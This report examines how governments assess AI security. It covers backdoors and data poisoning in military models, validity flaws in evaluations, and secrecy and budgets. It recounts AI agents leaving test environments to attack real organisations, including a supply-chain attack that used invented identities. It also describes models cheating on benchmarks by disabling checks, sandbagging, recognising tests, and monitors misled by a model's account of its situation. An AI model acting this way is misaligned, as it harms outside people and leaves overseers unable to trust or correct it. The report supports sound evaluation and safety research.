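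Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems, a defence company, won a $3.9 million SABER contract. SAM Daily's notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to 1 February 2026. DARPA planned several awards, so the $3.9 million is only part of the programme's budget. If the planned 24 months began with this contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would end in late 2027.

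No results from either exercise appear to be public. DARPA expected some of the work to be secret. A detailed account of how to blind an army's vehicles would help its enemies, but secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the results, as they can with the models TrojAI published.

### Deciding that the evidence is good enough

No test can show that a system is safe from every attack, so someone has to decide when there is enough evidence to use it. The US Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use. DARPA says the department has well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity in the field, but nothing comparable for attacks on AI. An official may therefore have good evidence that a drone's radio link is secure, but very little evidence about whether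 a painted net can fool its camera.

British defence engineers traditionally use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, evidence that a model identifies tanks in a desert does not support its use in a forest, or in a desert where an enemy has started to paint patterns on its tanks.

Assessors also need evidence suited to the specific danger. If a drone completes 300 varied test flights without a failure, its failure rate in similar conditions is probably below 1%, because a drone that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of such a run. The same flights provide almost no evidence about whether the drone has a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger appears by chance on one flight in a million, 300 flights have a 0.03% chance of revealing it, but an enemy who knows the trigger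 can produce it deliberately, even on the first day of a war.

Officials therefore need to know where a model came from as well as how it performs. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a system card for AI that national security bodies buy from outside suppliers, a standard document covering legal questions, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. An official could use it to see who had labelled the drone's training images, or that the supplier had not said. The card also makes suppliers easier to compare, because each has to answer the same questions.

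One objection to the card is that the supplier fills in much of it. A company that wants a contract has reason to report its best results and describe its weaknesses vaguely. Even an honest company may not know that somebody has poisoned its data. Buyers often lack the skill to challenge what they read. In the British government's 2024 study, a healthcare insurer and a pension fund manager said they struggled to judge the AI security services that start-ups offered, and turned to academics for help.

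A government still needs the supplier's evidence, because only the supplier knows how it collected the data and trained the model. Others can also check written claims. If the card names the datasets, an inspector can ask to see them, and if it gives an accuracy figure, a government laboratory can repeat the test on its own images. The contract can require the supplier to allow both checks. One bank in the British study planned to write minimum security standards into its contracts, so that it could sue after a breach. This gives suppliers a reason to be careful, but suing does little to help an army whose drones have already stopped working.

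TrojAI is a better example of how to check performance. The teams that built detectors did not choose the test cases, see them beforehand or run the final test. A defence ministry could likewise check suppliers' systems with hidden tests and a red team that the supplier does not pay. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team or certification body for AI in critical systems. Either would have to repeat at least some of its work whenever the supplier retrained the model, since each update is another chance to introduce poisoned data.

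Independent testers still could not rule out a well-hidden backdoor in a large model, so the ministry depends partly on the supplier's records and partly on limiting the harm if those records are wrong. It could use the drone only to suggest targets and require a person to confirm each one with a different sensor. It could also keep some drones that run an unrelated model, so a single trigger could not disable the whole fleet.

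## AI agents that act without authorisation

An AI agent can do harm while working on the task its user set, even if no outsider has hijacked it. In 2026, agents built on several companies' models attacked real people and organisations during cyber tests, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI now lists unauthorised action by a model as a route to severe cyber harm, separate from misuse by malicious people.

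Propensity tests measure how often an AI model acts without authorisation. Evaluators give the model a legitimate goal, leave a forbidden route open and count how often the model takes it. Capability tests cannot measure this danger because they measure only how often a model achieves a goal it has been given. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range, for example, shows that it can take over a hardened network when told to, but not whether it would attack a company that nobody had mentioned.

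### An attack without an attacker

The usual definition of a threat requires an actor with capability, intent and opportunity. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The agent evidently had the capability and the opportunity, but it is hard to say whose intent was involved. OpenAI had no obvious motive to break into a health portal, so monitoring or deterring the company as if it were a hostile power would not have addressed the problem.

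Assigning the intent to the model doesn't help much either, because models that carry out similar attacks can give different accounts of what they are doing. In September Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which three of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. Opus 4.7's written reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5's reasoning called its targets simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. An unreleased research model made the same mistake and stopped when it found that they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

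An assessment can treat the agent itself as a threat actor and consider its propensity in place of intent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, is structured like a threat assessment, with a threat model, specific pathways to harm and relevant capabilities such as keeping secrets. Testers tempt the model, question it and change the information it is given to see whether its behaviour changes. They risk believing what the model writes about its motives. In July Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that conclusion in September and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own words.

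The other way is to treat the agent as a hazard, like a factory press that sometimes closes without warning. An engineer estimates how often the press fails and fits a guard. Assessors can similarly count an agent's failures over many runs, test the isolation and monitoring around it, and record near misses, without having to establish its intent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* favours this emphasis, arguing that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling because tests before deployment are not enough on their own.

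But a press can't mislead its inspector. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation. Assessors therefore need both approaches. They can estimate the danger as they would for a machine, but should design the barriers as they would against an intruder. The estimate might look like this:

*harmful acts = runs × share of runs with a temptation × chance of an attempt × chance that the barriers fail*

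A temptation here is a situation in which the permitted routes seem to have failed and a forbidden one looks promising. In an invented example, a company runs an agent a million times a year, and one run in 1,000 contains a temptation. The agent takes the forbidden route in 29% of those runs, and the barriers fail to stop it 1% of the time. The company should expect about three harmful acts a year. A propensity test estimates only the 29%, because the testers create the temptation themselves and usually remove some of the barriers.

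### The 122 runs of July

AISI's best-known evidence came from an accident in late July 2026, while it was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had live internet access to download tools, and that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions.

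In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being vigilant.

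Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that acted without authorisation as often as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of not doing so in nine runs.

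*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes seven of the unauthorised actions to one run, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how often such behaviour occurs. The number of runs is also an imperfect measure, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

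### A simulated test of the same behaviour

AISI then built a test to find out how common this behaviour was. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios written by an AI model. In each one, the tested model has to break into a named target on a simulated network. It finds notes on earlier failed attempts, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulates the computers and people involved, so none of the tested model's actions reach the real world.

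The researchers ran each scenario five times on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. These figures count serious attempts, including those in which the simulated maintainer blocked the malicious code, although news reports described them as completed attacks.

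*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same test on eight models, again with the filters off. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to see why runs stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
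| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. In their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as forbidden or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly concluded that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might carry out the attack, so a low score on a propensity test can partly reflect a lack of capability. The newer Claude models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested.

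### What the rates depend on

Developers design the filters to block this kind of activity, and Anthropic calculated that the ones on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The 29.2% figure is therefore not the rate an ordinary Astra customer should expect. It is more relevant to AI companies and government testers, who often run models without filters.

Souly and colleagues told the scenario-writing model which situations were likely to make Astra misbehave, so the 100 scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work. They also took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

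These ten scenarios do not account for the headline result. If the total includes their 50 runs, Astra still attacked in about 27% of runs on the other 90 scenarios.

Anthropic's own tests show how much the rate can change with the task. Its researchers built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the stated rules, so models had to give up or break them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with 60% in AISI's test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's.

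Evaluations can even rank the same models differently. OpenAI reported that, across its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, while AISI found Astra several times more likely than Sol to attack outsiders. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI tested many kinds of restriction, while AISI tested one kind of attack in situations that strongly encourage it. A buyer who saw only one finding could choose the wrong model for the job.

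The result also depends on what counts as an unsanctioned act. AISI divides an attack into five stages, from investigating an outside project to delivering malicious code. The first two stages, investigating a target and developing an attack privately, affect nobody outside the exercise. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%, so its rate more than triples if creating a fake identity counts as an unsanctioned act. It also ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have reached the later stages more often with more memory.

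Authorisation can be unclear. In the ten most tempting scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A person given that answer by a manager would have some excuse for going ahead, but the excuse is much weaker in the runs where Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, yet they attacked less often, so asking for permission isn't good evidence of restraint.

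### Would a test have predicted the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved company. The case is therefore a fair check on what government testers knew beforehand.

AISI's published work would already have supported a warning that agents could escape and might break rules to finish a cyber task. Its March benchmark measured whether agents could break out of the isolated environments in which testers run them. In April it described methods for studying when models act against their users' intentions, and on 21 July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. None of this work appears to have measured how often an agent would attack an outside organisation.

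The clearest sign that AISI did not expect such an attack is that it gave its agents open internet access in the same month. It later wrote that it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of what they did. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of its own incidents either. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

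If AISI's September test had existed in the spring, it would probably have revealed the tendency. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3%, 50 independent runs have a 96% chance of including at least one attack. But AISI based the test's scenarios on incidents that had already happened. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

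Even a better test might have come too late, because governments usually test a model shortly before its release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. To give a useful warning, a government would have to test models before their developers used them widely, and know how well the developers isolated them. Even that might not be enough, because according to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

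### Faulty set-ups or a tendency of the models?

Some evidence suggests that these incidents were configuration failures. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. The instructions told the models they had no internet access and didn't state which systems were in scope. At AISI, the internet access was deliberate, but in some runs incorrect instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. No instruction told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

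The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, except a fourth it already knew about. A Claude model did the detailed review, so the search may have missed some incidents, but it would probably have found a common problem. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

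The best evidence that some models tend to act without authorisation is that models behave differently in the same set-up. In AISI's simulated test, every model faced the same scenarios with the same filters missing, but the attack rate ranged from 0% to 60%. Differences in ability cannot fully explain this, since Mythos 5.1 is a later version of Mythos 5 and attacked far less often. AISI also found that some agents went beyond the July exercise even when they had the correct instructions.

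Järviniemi and colleagues tested the configuration explanation more directly. They cut off the record of Mythos 5's attack on the software project just before the malicious code went in, and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from there in a simulation. With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

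The clear prohibition made a large difference, as the extra sentence did for Astra. This supports the view that better instructions would prevent most of these attacks. But better information alone did not stop Mythos 5, so confusion about the facts probably does not explain its behaviour. When asked separately, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same mismatch between answers and actions.

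The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They had no access to the training data, so this explanation is still a guess. Anthropic, which had access, could not find a single cause.

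The two views concern different parts of the same risk. A faulty set-up gives a model an incentive to act without authorisation and removes the barriers to doing so, while a tendency makes the model more likely to act. Isolation is the more dependable remedy for a test, because a tester can fix a network connection immediately but cannot retrain someone else's model. It is less useful for an agent that needs email or internet access, so the owner has to rely on precise instructions, filters, monitoring and the choice of model.

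Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for armed forces, whose cyber units might well run a model without filters, on a live network, against a target chosen because it is hard to break into. Those conditions are close to those in AISI's July runs. An unauthorised attack on a third country's systems could look like a deliberate act by the state that owned the agent.

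## How well the assessments are validated

A faulty test can make an AI model look more dangerous than it is, or less. Validation means checking whether a result supports the conclusion officials draw from it. AISI and CAISI have both published studies of faults in their own tests, and these studies are the best public evidence of how far to trust the scores.

### Valid tests and reliable tests

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. CAISI's exploit tests have sometimes lacked it. In CAISI's internal version of the CVE-Bench benchmark, a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, and a scoring program checks for a specific effect, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed one task by overwhelming the server with endless random data. The model never used the flaw, so its pass was not evidence that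 it could write an exploit.

A test has external validity if its result holds outside the test. Active Site's laboratory trial may accurately measure how much mid-2025 models helped beginners with five harmless tasks, but still poorly predict what a trained chemist could do with a 2026 model. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other real organisations, which provided an unplanned check on tests run on cyber ranges (simulated networks). The break-ins show that skill on simulated networks can carry over to real ones, but they don't show how often this happens.

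A test is reliable if another team, or the same team on another day, would get the same result. Software benchmarks are less reliable than they look, because two teams can give the same model the same problems and report different scores without either making a mistake. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. AISI deals with this by stating the test conditions as part of the result. For example, it describes a time horizon as an estimate "in our testing setup, with 2.5M tokens per task", and only for tasks similar to its own.

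A reliable test can still be invalid. If ten teams had used CAISI's scoring program on GPT-4o's attack, all ten would have recorded a pass.

### Four sources of error

| Source of error | What happens | Effect on a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Testers give the model poor instructions, too few tools or too small a budget | Too low |
| Contamination | The model has seen the questions before, or can look up the answers | Too high |
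| Test recognition and deliberate underperformance | The model works out that it is in a test, and may hold back | Too low |
| Grader errors | An automated grader passes wrong answers or fails right ones | Either way |

For a security agency, a score that is too low is usually the more serious mistake, because the agency may miss a danger before a model's release. Too high a score may lead it to restrict a harmless model or misjudge how close a rival country is.

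AISI staff spent two weeks on elicitation for one leading model, improving the instructions, tools and structure around it without changing the model itself. AISI reports that success on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and that the improved set-up needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A criminal group could do the same work, so the earlier score understated what it could get from the model.

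Models also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers the records of 6,390 attempts at 71 cyber tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. Two used a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one on every turn.

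These failures can distort a score badly. If a filter stops 30% of a model's attempts and the model succeeds in 42% of all attempts, it has succeeded in 60% of those the filter let through. The 60% figure is the better estimate of what someone could do with the filter off, unless the filter mostly stopped attempts at the hardest tasks.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped it too soon. A simple formula shows how much a failure should change an assessor's mind:

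*chance of ability after a failure = a × f / (a × f + 1 − a)*

Here *a* is the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *f* is the chance that a model with the ability would fail anyway. If *a* is 50% and *f* is 60%, one failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability only to about 38%, while a genuine success would raise it to 100%.

Repeating the test helps only if a capable model could pass it. If a capable model would fail 60% of the time (*f* = 60%), ten independent failures would lower the chance that the tested model has the ability from 50% to under 1%. But if the budget is too small for any model to finish, *f* is 100%, and the chance stays at 50% however many times the model fails.

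AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete the attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview, and officials might have concluded that no model could take over such a network.

The token limit also changes AISI's estimate of a model's time horizon, the length of cyber task that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a limit of 2.5 million cuts off the longest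 tasks first.

AISI also measured how much the low limit understates progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

How much extra tokens help depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. On a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though there were only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The extra tokens added only about 0.3 points on one software benchmark and on medical questions. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those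 scores understate what the models can do.

Testers cannot just raise the token limit until scores stop rising. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts by each of ten models at 71 tasks would cost about $71,000. Using thirteen times as many tokens would cost correspondingly more.

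A success can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a run as solved if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs where the model received no feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks they checked. Whether this matters depends on whether the user can tell which answer is right. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked and can discard the failures, but a novice with five different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may not be able to tell which one it is.

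### Known questions and mistaken graders

Contamination can happen when a developer trains a model on data that includes the test questions, or when a model with internet access looks up the answers during the test.

GLM-5.2's results are consistent with contamination of its training data by benchmark questions, but don't prove it. Its developer, Z.ai, said the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 75%, only four points below the score it had earlier given the older Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by 18 points. Contamination may have inflated GLM-5.2's public score, but the two benchmarks also test different skills. Testing GLM-5.2 on new problems written in the style of SWE-Bench Verified, to see whether its score falls, would better separate these explanations.

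Answers that an agent finds during a test are easier to count, because its actions are on record. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how testers built it. They describe how CAISI used an AI tool to search its old records for cheating, and people then checked each success the tool flagged.

| Benchmark | How models won undeserved passes | Share of attempts |
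|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Disrupted the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. Most are too small to change an overall score much, but the effect differs between models. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, which added a percentage point to its score. CAISI found no such passes for the four other models it checked. Loopholes could distort CVE-Bench scores more, because CAISI's search covered only 15 of its tasks and one task with a loophole could add almost 7 points.

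Automated graders can also make honest mistakes. AISI uses AI models to mark its open-ended biology and chemistry questions, and describes improving these graders as a significant focus. If a grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and wrongly accepts a share *w* of wrong ones, a model whose true score is *p* will receive:

*reported score = s × p + w × (1 − p)*

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers (*s*) and 5% of wrong ones (*w*). A model whose true score is 10% then receives 14%, and one whose true score is 90% receives 86%. The grader overstates the weak model's score and understates the strong one's, which narrows the gap between them from 80 points to 72. Testers can correct the scores by having experts mark a sample of the same answers to estimate *s* and *w*.

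### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual in a propensity test and so look safer than it is. It may also hide what it can do by deliberately doing badly in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Agents can sometimes identify who is testing them. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

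There is little evidence so far that models sandbag (deliberately underperform) unless someone tells them to. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to underperform. If the records were a fair sample, this would put the true rate of such statements below about 0.1%. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently.

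That limit applies only to sandbagging that a model writes down and the monitor detects. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all the models it studied sometimes tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Models may also be able to sandbag without writing about it. The 2,700 records also came from AISI's testing up to 2025, so they are not evidence about the models of 2026.

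AISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, studied whether testers could detect sandbagging that left no written trace. A red team prepared ten models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and a blue team tried to identify those models. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the study evaluated ten detection methods. Better prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that further training did, and that a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes also improved honest models, so a rise in score doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

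For a security assessor, the false alarms matter less than the ability that training recovers. If training raises a model's score, someone could get that performance from it, whatever made it fail earlier. But AISI says it often cannot train the closed models it tests. The method that worked best is therefore frequently unavailable for the most capable models, although attackers can use it on any open-weight model.

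*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that its test of ten models with one blue team was too small to estimate how often testers would catch a sandbagging model. The red team also built its sandbagging models from the same Llama model, so they were less varied than the models a government might have to test.

### Which checks have found mistakes

Reading transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did, has uncovered more of the publicly known mistakes than any other method. It revealed the undeserved passes in CAISI's old results and the refusals in AISI's. CAISI also realised that agents had found the answer to one hacking puzzle in a settings file where somebody had accidentally left it.

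Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were as long as a novel, and reading them all at an hour each would take one person more than three working years. AISI and CAISI therefore use AI tools to search transcripts and people to check what the tools find. AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results came from a model cheating. It doesn't say what share of the transcripts its staff read.

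That work matters because models often try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the record, since the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

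In one AISI test, a faulty set-up made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If no one had checked the record of the test, the testers would have scored it as an ordinary failure and counted their own mistake against the model.

People outside the testing bodies have found faults too, which they could find because the benchmarks were public. Users of SWE-Bench Verified reported that agents could read later fixes in the history of the code they were repairing. CAISI then searched its own records and found that Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some cases, but never at the official solution to its task. The developers of CVE-Bench closed several loopholes in their public version, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

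Reproducing a developer's scores tests whether an evaluator is running the model properly. CAISI reproduced GLM-5.2's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and on a 2026 maths contest. The match is good evidence that CAISI had installed the model correctly and that running it in a compressed format had not noticeably weakened it. It is little evidence about the cyber tests, which also depend on tools, long runs and a scoring program. The comparison also would not reveal contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would score well in both the developer's tests and CAISI's.

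Choosing a suite of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, guards against biased selection but cannot reveal a fault in the benchmarks. Testers who find a fault later must either keep a bad benchmark or change the suite after seeing the results, so they should publish the score with and without the change.

Two institutes can evaluate a model jointly without replicating each other's results. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gives one set of results, so readers cannot tell whether the institutes would have reached the same answer separately. AISI's work with the security company Irregular is closer to a replication. Each ran its own private cyber tasks with larger budgets, which AISI measured in tokens and Irregular in turns. Both found that recent models kept improving, and a fault in one organisation's tasks could not easily explain both findings.

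Open tools make replication easier. Inspect, the testing software that AISI published in 2024, lets another team run the same test in the same way, and CAISI used it to rebuild ExploitBench. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open tool for searching transcripts that AISI worked on with Meridian Labs, a software group. But a bug in Inspect could give AISI and CAISI the same wrong answer, so at least some important results should come from teams that use different software.

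### What secrecy protects and what it removes

Governments have two good reasons to keep tests secret. Secrecy prevents contamination, and it keeps details of attacks and laboratory procedures from people who would use them. Only the first reason applies to PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite ordinary programs, but both apply to AISI's high-risk biology tasks.

The risks of contamination and misuse justify different periods of secrecy. Contamination no longer matters once testers retire a benchmark, so they can then publish the harmless questions for others to check. A procedure for making a dangerous virus needs to stay secret for longer because it is still dangerous after the test has ended.

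Secrecy also excludes people who might find mistakes. If SWE-Bench Verified had been classified, its outside users could not have reported that the code history contained answers. The problem is greatest when an official decision depends on the result, as with the classified cyber threshold in US Executive Order 14409, whose review is disputed.

Some of the information governments withhold would not help an attacker. AISI published the odds ratio from its virus-recovery study but not the two groups' success rates, which contain no information about viruses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models behind its results because AISI wanted to show trends, not compare developers. That is a reasonable aim, but without the names, outsiders can't test the same models and compare the scores. A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of tasks, the success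 rates, the token limits, the margins of error and how often graders disagreed with experts.

Other arrangements keep more of the benefits of openness. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench mixes public and private tasks. If CAISI published separate scores for each, outsiders could repeat the public part. Results close to CAISI's would support its methods, and a much lower score on the private tasks than on the public ones would suggest contamination. TrojAI hid its test models during the competition and published them afterwards. Delayed publication works well for software, but a government could not do the same with dangerous biology tasks.

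Where assessment material must stay secret, a government could give outside experts security clearance and let them examine the questions, scoring and transcripts. They could find flaws that the agency's staff had missed and publish a conclusion without the secret details. But readers would have to trust people whom the government had chosen and could exclude from future work. To reduce this problem, the government could let a scientific academy choose the reviewers and agree beforehand not to edit their conclusion, except to remove classified details.

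The agency could also test the reviewers by hiding 20 known cases of cheating among several hundred transcripts and publishing how many they find. This would be a better test than measuring how often the reviewers agree with the agency, because cheating is rare on most benchmarks. If models cheat their way to a pass in 1% of runs, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time. AISI already checks its automated monitor against known examples, and the same test would work for people.

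## Who pays, who gets access and who decides

Good testing also requires money, access to models and the authority to act on the results. Britain spends roughly eight times as much on its civilian testing body as the United States spends on its own. But most leading closed models come from American companies, so a request from the White House can keep the newest ones from British testers. Neither government requires developers to submit models for testing.

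### Annual budgets and multi-year totals

Governments announce some budgets by the year and others as a total for several years, so the headline figures can mislead. CAISSI, the American testing centre, gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). AISI received £240 million in Britain's 2025 Spending Review. At about $1.32 to the pound, that is 32 times CAISSI's annual budget, but it covers several years.

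The Spending Review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so AISI's £240 million works out at £60 million to £80 million a year. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI gets about £60 million a year. That is consistent with spreading the £240 million over four years.

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one.

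| Body | Announced sum | Period | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | One year | £8 million |
| AISI, Spending Review | £240 million | Probably four years | £60 million |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | One to four years, if the range above is right | £30 million to £120 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, at its launch in 2024 | C$50 million | Five years | £5 million |

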